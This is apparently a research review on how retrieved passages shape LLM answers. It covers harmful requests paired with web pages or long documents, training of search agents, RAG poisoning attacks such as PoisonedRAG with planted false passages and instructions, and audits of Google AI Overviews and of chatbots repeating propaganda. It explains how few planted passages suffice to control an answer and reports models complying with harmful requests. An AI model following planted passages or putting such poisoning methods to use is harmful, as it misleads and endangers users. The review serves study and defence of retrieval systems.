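### Why warnings can raise compliance

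Surprisingly, even level 1 pages, which argue against a harmful act, made models more likely to help with it. Nawal and colleagues call this the safe source paradox. They report that the average harm score rose by 25%, from 1.80 to 2.25, which doesn't mean that 25% more responses were harmful. The score rose for seven of the eight models, and the rise was statistically reliable for five.

The researchers attribute this to a page on the subject activating related knowledge that the model already has. In one case, Qwen2.5-14B refused to write a threatening message on its own but wrote it when given a workplace page about fire evacuation that contained no threats. When the researchers hid the words specific to the harmful subject but kept the page's opposing tone, models went back to refusing.

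Indira Saravanan and Fraser saw a clear rise with on-topic documents in only one of their five models, perhaps because they prompted the models to use only the documents. The two studies also used different requests and judges.

The average score also depended on how the page reached the model. It was 2.66 when the model fetched the page itself, 2.47 when the researchers placed the same text directly in the prompt, as an ordinary RAG system does, and 2.44 when the model fetched the page before receiving the harmful request. Nawal and colleagues suggest that a model that has already started work on a request is less likely to refuse it.

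Splitting the pages into passages did not remove the effect. With only the passages that best matched the request, the score was still 0.88 higher than without retrieval.

The effect was much smaller in some commercial models. Opposing pages raised the harm score by 0.07 for Claude Sonnet and o4-mini and by 0.09 for GPT-4, all of which refused most of these requests with or without a page. The increases were larger for DeepSeek-V3 (0.22), Gemini 2.0 Flash (0.39) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.61). These figures exclude requests about copyright. All six models are well behind the leading ones of late 2026, so the paradox may be weaker or absent in current systems.

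A real page that opposes an act may also be longer, more official or less detailed than one that enables it, and no experiment with unaltered pages can hold all of these traits constant. The comparison between related and unrelated pages has the same weakness, but the difference there is larger and appears in all eight models.

When Llama Guard 3 received each harmful request together with its page, it flagged 86.1% of the pairs and none of 488 harmless pairs. It flagged only 35.0% when a neutral instruction to summarise the page replaced the harmful request, so most of its warnings depended on the request rather than the page. The guard may therefore miss harmful pages retrieved for innocent questions.

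### Harmful requests attached to long documents

Two separate projects are called LongSafety. The one by Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) measured how often models respond safely to harmful requests about long documents. The other, described below, both trains and tests models.

Lu and colleagues paid 46 annotators to find English web documents on sensitive subjects and write requests about them that could lead to unsafe responses. A typical case pairs a news report or research article with a request to misuse its subject. The final set has 1,543 cases, which average 5,424 words of text and sometimes include several related documents. The documents are coherent, unlike the shuffled sentences in the listing task, but the harm usually comes from the request rather than the documents.

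Each of 16 models, all from 2024 or earlier, answered every case twice, once with the request before the document and once with it after. A case counted as safe only if both responses were safe. Three copies of GPT-4o mini, each with its own role, together judged the responses, and their judgments matched human labels on 92% of 500 test responses.

Only two models, both versions of Claude 3.5, had safety rates above 55%. Every model did worse with the document than with the request alone, but the comparison is uneven because a model needed two safe responses to pass with the document and only one without it. If a model responds safely to a fraction s of the requests and its two responses are independent, it will pass a fraction s² of cases (third column of the table) even if the document has no effect. Responses to the same request usually agree, so this rule should lower the safety rate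 by less than that.

| Model | Safe, request alone (s) | s² | Safe both times, with document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9% | 80.8% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 54.3% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.2% | 41.2% | 37.1% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 44.7% | 20.0% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.6% | 58.7% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.2% | 55.1% | 13.4% |

The scoring rule cannot explain the drop for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, so the document must have had a large effect on those models. The rule could account for all of Mixtral's drop.

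The position of the request may also matter. In two published examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama-3.1-70B complied when the request came before the document and refused when it came after. RAG prompts usually end with the question, so the safer order may be the more common one. The average safety rate was 46.3% for answering questions and below 30% for writing, rewriting, summarising or listing ideas.

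### Length and subject in natural text

Lu and colleagues ran two smaller tests to find out why safety fell. In one, they varied the content of the text added to 400 requests but kept its length constant. Four models from the GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 families were least safe with the original, relevant document. Random words had about the same effect as documents on other subjects. Relevance made a large difference for the GPT-4o models and a smaller one for the Llama models.

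The other test varied the length of the text. For 200 cases with more than 8,000 words of text, the researchers split each document into 100-word paragraphs and ranked the paragraphs by relevance to the harmful subject. They then built shorter versions from the highest-ranked paragraphs.

The GPT-4o models became much less safe with the first 500 words but changed little as the text grew, while the Llama models kept getting less safe. The added paragraphs were less and less relevant, so relevance alone is unlikely to explain the Llama models' continued decline, and length probably contributed. In Indira Saravanan and Fraser's test, random articles made models safer, but those prompts were shorter.

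Safety instructions helped far more here than in the agent tests. The stronger of two existing safety prompts, which tells a model to put safety ahead of helpfulness, raised GPT-4o's safety rate from 40.4% to 95.2% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 13.4% to 84.4%. Lu and colleagues applied it only to cases meant to provoke unsafe responses, so its effect on refusals of harmless requests is unknown.

### Harmful statements inside documents

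*LongSafety* (2024) comes closer to the problem of a harmful passage. Huang, Liu and colleagues built a training set of about 17,000 examples, averaging 40,900 tokens, and a test of about 1,000 examples called LongSafetyBench. Both include examples with harm in the question, in part of the document, or throughout it.

Four of the ten test tasks place harmful text inside an otherwise harmless document:

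- One inserts a harmful statement at a chosen depth in texts of 4,000 to 100,000 tokens and asks about it.
- Another mixes harmful statements with morally good ones and asks the model to pick out only the harmful ones.
- A third adds harmful content to real documents, such as product manuals and government reports, and asks about the added part.
- The last gives the model a legitimate goal and a long text about how to achieve it, with one improper method among the suggestions, and then asks for advice.

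The advice task most closely matches the heart-medication example, because the question is innocent and only one part of the document is harmful. However, a language model wrote most of the surrounding text, so the document is not natural.

All the tasks are multiple choice. The four options typically represent misunderstanding the task, missing the relevant information, giving an unsafe response and giving a safe one. Choosing the safe option is easier than writing a safe answer, so a model that chooses correctly could still repeat the bad advice when answering in its own words.

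Another weakness is that truncation may have removed some of the harmful insertions before the model received the text. In the main test, the researchers cut the middle out of any text above 32,000 tokens. The real documents in the third task average 28,919 words, so they would often exceed this limit.

### Training on long inputs

Huang and colleagues trained six open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, to respond safely to the long examples. The share of safe choices rose for all six. The table shows averages of their published results for each of the three situations.

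| Where the harm is | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the question | 44.6% | 55.7% | 11.2 points |
| In part of the document | 52.0% | 54.1% | 2.1 points |
| Throughout the document | 35.8% | 47.4% | 11.6 points |
| All tasks | 44.9% | 52.6% | 7.7 points |

On partly harmful documents, training improved five of the six models by 1.5 to 8 points, but Llama-3.2-3B fell from 52.5% to 43.5%. This contradicts the paper's statement that every model improved in every situation. Training therefore helped least in the situation most like a single bad passage among good ones.

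Huang and colleagues also tested whether the training examples needed to be long. They trained two models on the same questions and responses without the long documents, and mixed in ordinary long-text training. Llama-3.1-8B's safe choices rose from 43.2% to 50.4% without the documents and to 54.5% with them. Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 51.4% to 59.1% without them and to 63.7% with them. Long examples therefore added four to five percentage points, less than the gain from training without them. General ability stayed about the same or improved in most of the tests.

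### Training search agents

Search agents need a different kind of training because they choose their own queries. Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSearch: Do Not Trade Safety for Utility in LLM Search Agents*, trained agents to be both accurate and safe. (Dong and colleagues' *SafeSearch*, which tested health questions, is a separate project.)

The method uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many responses and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. For ordinary questions, the reward was for a correct answer. For harmful requests, leaving out a small penalty for bad formatting, it was

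R = 0.5 × [s + 0.01 × (v₁ + 0.9v₂ + 0.81v₃)]

where s is the score for the final response and v₁, v₂ and v₃ are the scores for up to three search queries. A safe response earned s = 1 to 4, depending on how helpful it was within safe limits, and an unsafe one earned −1.5. A safe query earned 1 and an unsafe query −3.5. The helpfulness scale discouraged the agent from simply refusing everything.

The tests used two sets of plainly harmful requests and one set of jailbreaks, which are requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards. The agents searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The table gives the share of Qwen2.5-7B's responses that were harmful and the model's accuracy on trivia questions.

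| System | Harmful requests, first set | Harmful requests, second set | Jailbreaks | Trivia accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 16.2% | 14.3% | 81.7% | 39.2% |
| Plain RAG | 44.3% | 51.0% | 87.3% | 48.8% |
| Search agent, untrained | 29.1% | 27.3% | 83.9% | 45.5% |
| Agent trained for accuracy | 32.4% | 36.3% | 87.3% | 54.9% |
| The same agent, unsafe documents removed | 31.7% | 35.2% | 85.7% | 55.1% |
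| Agent trained for accuracy and safety | 2.2% | 0.2% | 1.9% | 54.9% |

Plain RAG was worse than the untrained agent because it retrieved documents for every request, while the agent could choose not to search. Removing unsafe documents hardly helped, which agrees with the Bloomberg finding that most unsafe answers followed safe documents.

Safety training cut harmful responses by more than 90% without lowering accuracy. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B improved less and still gave harmful responses to about 15% of the plain requests and 49% of the jailbreaks. The same model, GPT-OSS-20B, judged safety in training and in the final tests, so the agents may partly have learned what this judge accepts. The training requests also came from the same collection as the jailbreak test.

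The change in search behaviour explains much of the gain. On the second set of harmful requests, the agent trained for safety searched 4.9% of the time, compared with 68.6% for the agent trained for accuracy, because it had learned to recognise harmful requests and respond without searching. The query scores were tiny compared with the score for the final response, but without them the harmful share on that set was 5.8% instead of 0.2%.

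This remedy does little when an innocent question retrieves a harmful passage. For example, a patient's question about heart tablets justifies a search, and the query would also be safe. Zhan and colleagues did not reward ignoring bad advice in the results, and they note that the open web contains more harmful material than their Wikipedia collection.

### Isolating a single passage

The effect of one harmful passage is the difference between two rates:

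P(harmful answer | documents with the passage) − P(harmful answer | same documents without it)

Unaltered pages rarely provide the rate without the bad passage, because nobody has an otherwise identical page that lacks it. Dong and colleagues turned search on and off for 1,000 health questions, which changed all the sources at once, and HarmURLBench compares whole pages, so neither test isolates the effect of a single passage.

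Averages over natural search results can also hide rare harm. Yu and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-3B on 250 harmless prompts and found no significant difference in safety between responses with web access (4.45 out of 5) and without it (4.39). If searches for 2% of those prompts had returned a harmful passage, only five responses could have been affected.

By a rough calculation, a natural test could need tens of thousands of questions. Suppose a harmful passage raises the rate of dangerous answers from 1% to 3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual significance level, a study needs about 760 questions with such a passage and 760 without. If 2% of ordinary questions retrieve one, as they would with 20 independent draws from a collection that is 0.1% harmful, researchers would have to run about 38,000 questions to find 760 that do.

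An experimenter can add the passage to real search results for as many questions as the study needs and keep everything else the same. The result then depends on how the experimenter wrote the passage and where they placed it, as in tests with planted pages.

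## Tests with false or planted passages

Several research groups have measured how a single passage affects an answer by choosing or writing the passage and adding it to the prompt. Most of these passages contain false statements, and a few contain instructions to the model. The questions are usually innocent, so these tests are closer to the heart-medication example than tests with harmful requests are.

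False advice, like the sentence about heart tablets, may contain nothing that a toxicity filter would flag. It does harm only if the model repeats it as true. A planted instruction can look just as harmless, and does harm if the model follows it.

### One medical document at a time

For *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025), Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues took yes-or-no questions about treatments from the Health Misinformation Tracks of TREC, a long-running series of search-engine evaluations. The 2020 questions concern COVID-19, and the 2021 questions cover general health, such as whether zinc supplements improve pregnancy. Human assessors had already labelled real web pages and news articles for each question as helpful if they agreed with the medical consensus or harmful if they contradicted it. The researchers kept the questions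 with at least one document of each kind, 22 on COVID-19 and 27 on general health. They added false documents that a language model had written for the same questions in an earlier project.

Six models answered the questions with no document and then with one document at a time. A judge model decided whether each answer took the correct side. The table gives the share of correct answers on the general-health questions. The last column covers the most misleading type of machine-written document.

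| Model | No document | Helpful page | Harmful page | Machine-written falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9% | 98.2% | 37.7% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5 | 81.6% | 98.7% | 43.4% | 2.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 70.4% | 97.4% | 36.0% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 63.0% | 92.6% | 33.7% | 1.3% |
| Phi-4 | 66.7% | 96.5% | 34.8% | 2.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 81.6% | 93.9% | 38.3% | 0.4% |

The models usually knew the right answer and gave it up when a document contradicted it. One ordinary bad web page took GPT-4.1 from about nine correct answers in ten to fewer than four. GPT-5 was only slightly more resistant. (The first column rests on 27 answers per model, so the differences between models there mean little.)

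On the COVID-19 questions, a harmful page lowered GPT-4.1's score only from 86.3% to 70.3%, though the worst machine-written documents lowered it to 19.2%. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers trained models more heavily to resist pandemic misinformation. Heavy coverage of COVID-19 in the training data could have the same effect.

Some machine-written documents were less harmful than real ones. GPT-4.1 got 61 to 63% of the general-health questions right when given harmful pages that a language model had reworded, compared with 37.7% when given the original pages. Documents labeled "harmful" can therefore have very different effects.

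When the question presupposed the wrong answer, for instance by attributing it to the user's doctor, GPT-4.1's accuracy without documents fell from 88.9% to 66.7%. With a helpful page, it was 93.0%.

### Number, proportion and order

Amirshahi and colleagues then gave GPT-4.1 mixtures of good and bad documents. The results below are for the worst type of machine-written bad document and general-health questions phrased by a user who leans towards the right answer. Mixtures of ten contain segments of up to 512 words instead of whole documents.

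| Material in the prompt | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 92.5% |
| One false document | 1.7% |
| One helpful, then one false | 39.1% |
| One false, then one helpful | 45.0% |
| Eight false segments, two helpful | 4.35% |
| Eight helpful segments, two false | 100% |

Adding one good document to one bad one undid less than half the damage, and the model still did far worse than it would have with no documents. When a clear majority of the segments were helpful, the false ones had no effect. No test used a share of false segments between 20% and 50%, so it is unclear how large the majority has to be.

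The 100% score is also uncertain because it seems to be based on only about 23 questions. The published scores for these mixtures move in steps of about 4.35 points, which is one question in 23. A true failure rate as high as 12% could still produce no failures in 23 attempts.

The order of the documents made little difference. Amirshahi and colleagues note that the margins of error for the two orders mostly overlap. In all three examples they quote, however, accuracy was six to eight points higher when the helpful document came second, so the later document may have a small advantage. In the mixtures of ten, the majority always came first, so order and proportion changed together.

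### A few passages among millions

The health tests supply the documents directly, but an attacker must also get the retriever to select a planted passage. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested how many planted passages that takes. They chose 100 factual questions from each of three datasets and picked a wrong answer for each. For every wrong answer, they added five supporting passages to collections of 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million texts.

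The system retrieved five texts per question and passed them to PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023. PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions, even though the simulated attacker had no access to it or the retriever. GPT-4 did about as badly. With a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages, the attack succeeded 94 to 100% of the time.

The size of the collection gave almost no protection. Planted passages filled 89 to 100% of the five places in the prompt, so the model usually had few other passages to use. A more informative test fixed the number of planted passages among the five. The table gives the share of questions for which the model gave the attacker's answer. Natural Questions comes from Google searches, HotpotQA has questions that need two Wikipedia articles, and MS MARCO comes from Bing searches.

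| Planted passages among five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

A single planted passage with four others beside it controlled the answer about half the time.

The attack was also hard to notice. On 1,000 other questions, the system retrieved a planted passage only 0.3% of the time, and none of the answers changed. An operator who checked a sample of ordinary questions would probably find nothing wrong. A filter for unnatural-sounding text did not help much, because it could not catch most planted passages without also flagging a large fraction of the clean ones.

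Zou and colleagues also planted direct instructions to give a particular answer. These succeeded on 62% of questions in Natural Questions, 93% in HotpotQA and 71% in MS MARCO. The retriever selected the instructions less often than false statements on Natural Questions and MS MARCO, which at least partly explains their lower success there. On HotpotQA, where nearly all of the five retrieved passages were instructions, they worked almost as well as false statements.

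These success rates count any answer that contains the attacker's words. In one case, GPT-4 wrote that John Williams composed *The Phantom of the Opera* in an alternate universe, then correctly named Andrew Lloyd Webber as the real composer. The automatic check counted this as a successful attack. When people judged the Natural Questions answers instead, the success rate against GPT-4 fell from 97% to 92%. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) argue more broadly that attack success rates don't separate mentioning a false answer from endorsing it, or the influence of one passage from the mix of evidence around it.

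### Stronger models and more varied systems

In later tests, attacks succeeded less consistently. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 attacks and found that they worked well on five standard question sets but much less well on expanded versions of those sets. *Confundo* (2026) reports that earlier attacks also weaken when a system splits documents into passages before indexing them, as real systems do, because the split can break up the planted text.

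A newer model offers some protection at best. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) ran 15 attack scenarios on each of five models. Seven succeeded against GPT-5.3 and 14 against Llama 4. With so few scenarios, the true success rate for GPT-5.3 could be from about 20% to 75%. *DenialRAG* (2026) tested eight models against attacks that plant only one document. It concluded that these attacks are a persistent threat, but that their success depends strongly on the type of document.

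Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, varied the parts of the system instead. They tested 432 combinations of dataset, retriever, k, passage size, model and number of databases on 100 pairs of similar questions. Some of their average effects were:

- **Model:** the attack succeeded about 17 percentage points more often with GPT-oss-120B than with Llama 4 Scout, which declined to answer more often.
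- **Retriever:** success was 7 points lower with dense retrieval than with BM25, and 14 points lower with a retriever that follows links between related documents.
- **Databases:** adding a clean second copy of the collection lowered success by about 4 points. Planting false text in both copies raised it by about 6.

Llama 4 was the easiest model to mislead in *Semantic Chameleon* but the more cautious of the two models tested in this study. The two tests may have used different versions of Llama 4, but model rankings do not transfer well from one test to another. Passage size had little effect, though Pereira and colleagues compared only 512 and 768 tokens, and a short planted paragraph could fit whole into a passage of either size.

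Retrieving more passages (a larger k) can bring more planted passages into the prompt, but once they are all there, a further increase adds only other text. Raising k from 2 to 5 increased the chance that a planted passage entered the prompt by about nine percentage points, because some planted passages ranked just below the top two. In Zou and colleagues' test on HotpotQA, the share of questions given the attacker's answer fell from 99% at k = 5 to 41% at k = 50, where the five planted passages made up a tenth of those retrieved. The share at k = 50 was higher when Zou and colleagues planted more than five passages per question.

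### When harmless passages outvote a harmful one

Harmless text makes harmful passages harder to detect even when it is unrelated to the harm, as random Wikipedia filler did in the tests of guard models. Harmless text protects the answer more reliably when it contradicts the false passage.

Two of the results above, both from tests in which a fifth of the material was false, illustrate the difference. With one planted passage in five, the system gave the attacker's answer about half the time, whereas two false segments in ten caused almost no errors on the health questions. The eight helpful segments came from pages that human assessors had chosen because they supported the right answer. The four clean passages in Zou and colleagues' test were the next ones in the ranking, and some may not have contained the answer. Even without an attack, that system answered only 70 to 83% of the questions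 correctly. The tests also used different models and types of question, so the comparison is only suggestive.

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) states that the PoisonedRAG attack works only when planted texts outnumber those containing the correct answer. This is consistent with the success of single planted passages if the other four retrieved passages often lacked the answer, since the planted passage would then outnumber the correct ones.

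In an example from Zou and colleagues, GPT-4 was asked who wrote the carol "What Child Is This?" It received a planted passage naming John Newton and a genuine one that named William Chatterton Dix and gave the date and some background. GPT-4 correctly answered Dix.

In the heart-medication example, the 19 harmless passages might cover doses, side effects and diet without mentioning whether patients can stop their tablets. The bad advice would then be 1% of the text but the only evidence on that point. None of these experiments tested this case with medical documents. If several passages instead told patients never to stop without consulting a doctor, the health results suggest that GPT-4.1 would usually answer correctly. Defences that answer from each passage separately and then take a vote also need enough passages that address the question.

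### Measuring a passage's influence

Gerami and colleagues propose an influence score, which estimates how much each retrieved passage contributed to an answer. It relies on semantic entropy, a measure of how much a model's answers differ in meaning when it responds to the same prompt several times. If every answer means the same thing, the entropy H is 0. If half the answers say one thing and half say the opposite, H is 1 bit. The score for passage i is

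influence of i = H(answers given all passages) − H(answers given only passage i)

Suppose that, given all 20 passages on heart medication, the model is equally likely to advise stopping or continuing the tablets, so H = 1. Given only the bad passage, it always advises stopping, so H = 0 and the passage scores 1. Given only a passage about diet, its answers are still evenly divided, so that passage scores 0.

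To test the score, Gerami and colleagues replaced one of five retrieved documents with a planted one and collected 1,000 wrong answers from each of three datasets. The planted document had the highest score in 86% of cases and was among the top three in every case. A random ranking would put it first 20% of the time. Asking the model which document it had used was nearly as good, with 73 to 87% correct depending on the model and dataset, compared with 77 to 92% for the score.

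This supports the idea that one passage among five can dominate an answer, but it doesn't show how often that happens, because Gerami and colleagues kept submitting questions until they had enough wrong answers and scored only those. The table of planted passages among five is better evidence of frequency.

The score is also limited because its first term is the same for every passage, so the ranking depends only on how uniform the model's answers are when it has each passage alone. A passage that made the model always advise continuing the tablets would also score 1, even if the final answer was to stop.

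*When Context Bites* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B became more confident with poisoned context and gave more similar answers over ten attempts. Gerami and colleagues, by contrast, expected planted text to lower the model's confidence by introducing conflicting information. The similarity of the answers could still explain why planted documents get high influence scores, since the score is higher for passages that produce uniform answers. The finding also means that a confident answer doesn't show that the evidence behind it was sound.

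### How the retriever sets the harmful share

The proportion of harmful passages can be far higher in the prompt than in the collection. BehnamGhader and colleagues added 520 harmful passages to text from a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Zou and colleagues obtained about 21 million passages from a copy of the same date. If the two collections were of similar size, only about 0.0025% of the passages in BehnamGhader and colleagues' collection were harmful.

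Even so, five of the six retrievers ranked a harmful passage first for 91 to 99% of the requests, and the sixth, DPR, did so for 43%. These figures count any harmful passage, including one written for a different request. The passage written for the request itself came first 16 to 61% of the time.

Some newer retrievers accept detailed instructions about what to find, which makes the selection more precise. BehnamGhader and colleagues wrote ten different harmful passages for each of 50 requests, and a detailed query for each passage. Promptriever, one such retriever, ranked the matching passage at 2.09 on average, on a scale from 0 (top) to 100 (lowest).

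Those users were asking for harmful material, but Amirshahi and colleagues tested ordinary health questions. They had a reranker choose the ten best segments from all their documents. Machine-written false documents made up about 78% of the collection but 92 to 94% of the selected segments, while helpful pages made up 13% of the collection and 5% of the selected segments. The comparison is approximate because long documents yield more segments. With these segments, GPT-4.1 answered 24.9% of the COVID-19 questions and 13.0% of the general-health questions correctly.

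No ordinary collection is 78% false, so accuracy in a real system should be much higher. The reranker's scores are more worrying, because it scored segments from the false documents as more relevant than those from the helpful ones.

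## Failures recorded in deployed retrieval systems

Incidents and audits involving public products can show that bad answers reach users, but they rarely show whether a retrieved passage was responsible and, if so, which one. An outsider usually sees only the question, the answer and some links, whereas researchers who plant passages in an experiment know exactly what the model received.

The best-documented cases involve Google's AI Overviews, which are summaries that a Gemini model writes above the ordinary search results, and chatbots that search the web.

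### Rocks and glue

Google released AI Overviews to everyone in the United States in May 2024, and users soon shared absurd answers. One, quoted by Fortune (2024), said that "eating the right rocks can be good for you" because of their minerals. Another recommended mixing an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into pizza sauce to hold the cheese in place.

The rocks answer is unusual because Google explained where it came from. According to Google's *AI Overviews: About last week*, hardly anyone had searched for how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, and hardly any serious page discussed the question. A geological software company had republished a satirical article about it, apparently from the Onion, and the overview linked to that copy. Google calls this a data void, a subject on which little good material exists. The harmful text was therefore close to the only relevant text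 available, rather than one passage among many sound sources.

Google attributes the glue answer to a joke on a discussion forum. It did not publish any other passages the model received, so the joke may have been the only passage or one among ordinary cooking advice.

Google did not mention any injuries from either answer in its account. It also warned that many of the screenshots were fake, including some that showed dangerous advice about smoking while pregnant and leaving dogs in cars. A screenshot is weak evidence unless the operator confirms it or someone else reproduces the answer.

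Google reported more than a dozen changes. Some stop a summary from appearing, for instance when a query makes no sense. Others limit satire, as well as user-written material that could mislead. These limits depend on the type of source, and recognising a source's type is easier than judging whether a passage is true.

User-written material now makes up a fairly small part of what the summaries cite. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) submitted 55,393 trending queries to Google in March and April 2026. Social media, video and forum sites accounted for 14.2% of the links in the overviews, compared with 49.9% of the links on the first page of results. For health queries, their share of the links in the overviews was 10.7%. Without the same measurement from early 2024, it is unclear how much of this is due to the changes.

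### Health answers in 2026

In January 2026, Google removed AI Overviews from some health searches after a Guardian investigation. One answer had told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat food. In Search Engine Journal's *The Guardian: Google AI Overviews Gave Misleading Health Advice*, a director of the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK calls this advice "completely incorrect" and warns that following it could leave a patient too unwell for treatment. Another answer listed a pap test, which screens for cervical cancer, as a test for vaginal cancer.

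Google's AI Overviews answered searches about liver blood tests with numerical ranges, without explaining that normal values depend on age, sex, medication and other factors. A patient with liver disease could mistake an abnormal result for a normal one and delay treatment. Google removed the overviews for two of these queries, but reworded versions such as "LFT reference range" still produced them at first, as Mathur (2026) reports in *Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm*.

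Google declined to comment on the removals but said that many of the examples were incomplete screenshots. It also said that its clinicians had found the information in many of the examples accurate and supported by high-quality websites.

Google did not release the retrieved text, so the source of these errors cannot be located. If Google's description of the sources is right, there may have been no harmful passage. A good page about liver tests could give the ranges and explain why they vary, and the summary could keep only the numbers. Advice to eat less fat is sensible for many people who do not have pancreatic cancer. Checking each passage with a filter would give no reason to remove either page.

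The Guardian also found that the same search could give different summaries at different times, drawn from different sources. An investigator who repeats a search later may therefore be examining different passages.

By June 2026, a German court had held Google liable for false answers in AI Overviews, as Bonk (2026) reported in *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*.

### An audit with physicians' criteria

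In a larger test in September 2026, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, submitted 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations published by OpenAI with physician-written grading criteria. Overviews appeared for 96.4% of the questions.

For 2,065 of the questions with overviews, physicians had named at least one specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim that an answer should avoid. The overview made at least one such claim in 22.2% of these cases (about 458). Of the overviews for the 413 questions that called for an emergency referral, 94.9% gave one with suitable urgency and about 21 did not. GPT-4.1 graded the overviews. In an earlier sample, it had agreed with physicians slightly better than they agreed with one another.

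Omissions were more common than false statements and accounted for 89% of the points the overviews lost on accuracy. An earlier audit, *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025), also found important omissions. Only 11% of the overviews it collected for 1,508 real queries about pregnancy and baby care contained medical safeguards.

The 22.2% does not measure how often harmful passages get into answers. Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well an overview's cited pages supported its statements and its score for accuracy and completeness. Overviews without citations scored about the same as those with them (40.4% and 39.2% of the available points). The model may rely mostly on its parametric knowledge, the system may look for citations after writing the answer, or the sources may be out of date. Agnoli and colleagues could not separate these explanations.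 Doing so would require comparing Gemini's answers with and without retrieval.

In one example, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview told the parent to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended. The instruction probably came from somewhere else, possibly from other pages that the model received but did not cite.

### Support from a source is not accuracy

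Several audits check whether an overview's statements match its sources, and their results differ widely. Agnoli and colleagues estimate that cited pages supported 56.7% of checkable statements, with an uncertainty range of 45% to 69%. Xu and colleagues found support for 89.0% of 98,020 claims, and for 94.8% of those about health.

The methods explain at least part of this difference. Xu and colleagues used trending queries, mostly a few words long, while half of the HealthBench questions had 31 words or more. Only 74 of the overviews Xu and colleagues studied concerned health. They also compared each claim with every page the overview cited, which made it more likely that they would find support. The automatic checker Agnoli and colleagues used was stricter than human coders, which their estimate corrects for, while the few errors Xu and colleagues found in their own checker all overstated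 support.

Neither figure measures how dangerous a harmful passage is. An overview that accurately repeats a page's false advice, such as to stop taking heart tablets, counts as fully supported. The rocks answer would probably have counted as supported too.

Unsupported statements indicate a different problem, in which the model adds or distorts something. Removing harmful passages would do little to prevent this. Checking that each statement has a source would help, but it would not detect false sources.

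### Chatbots and state propaganda

Audits of propaganda start from known false claims, so the origin of a falsehood is easier to trace. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on claims from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025) reported that the chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, 48.2% of responses debunked the claim and 18.2% were inconclusive. The same article puts the network at 150 domains and about 3.6 million articles.

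Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, criticised this audit for withholding its full list of prompts and for choosing obscure ones. On 22 April 2025 they ran their own test with 13 prompts, four chatbots and two locations, repeating each combination four times for a total of 416 responses. Only 21 responses (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site.

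All 34 links came from narrow prompts about details that mainstream news had not covered. Fourteen came from prompts that NewsGuard had used, and 20 from prompts written to match specific Pravda stories. Prompts about widely debunked claims produced none. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the chatbots cited the network because there was little else to retrieve, as with the rocks article, and not because Russia had manipulated them.

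The evidence supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. An attacker who plants pages for particular questions would produce the same pattern, since such pages rarely appear for other questions, as the PoisonedRAG experiments found. A propaganda network can also create a data void by inventing a story that no reliable outlet has reason to cover. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that some voids may be artificial.

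Their figures also suggest that retrieval from Pravda sites caused few of the 21 false answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave about 14 of them, whereas nearly all the Pravda links came from Microsoft's Copilot. Only four false answers used a Pravda link to support the claim. The other 17 could have come from other websites, from parametric knowledge or from a failure to question the prompt.

Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that the rate of false claims in NewsGuard's broader monthly test doubled in the year to August 2025, during which companies gave chatbots web access and made them decline fewer questions. Because both changes happened over the same period, the increase cannot be attributed to retrieval alone. Mistral's rate, however, stayed at 37% (Euronews, 2025).

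### The July 2026 audit

A more recent test, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), found better results. NPR and NewsGuard chose 15 false stories spread by Russia, China or Iran since December 2025. They wrote a neutral question and a leading one about each, then put all 30 questions to six chatbots with web access. They also collected results and AI summaries from search engines.

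The chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time on average, and were less likely than the first page of search results to leave it entirely unchallenged. Together, the summaries from Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo debunked most of the stories, but they left more unchallenged than the search results did. Bing's summaries failed more often than they succeeded.

This looks like an improvement on the 48.2% debunked in March 2025, but the two tests used different stories and different sets of chatbots. Also, with only thirty questions, a chatbot that debunks 75% of them could have a true rate on similar questions from about 57% to 87%, and the range is actually wider because the questions come in pairs about the same story.

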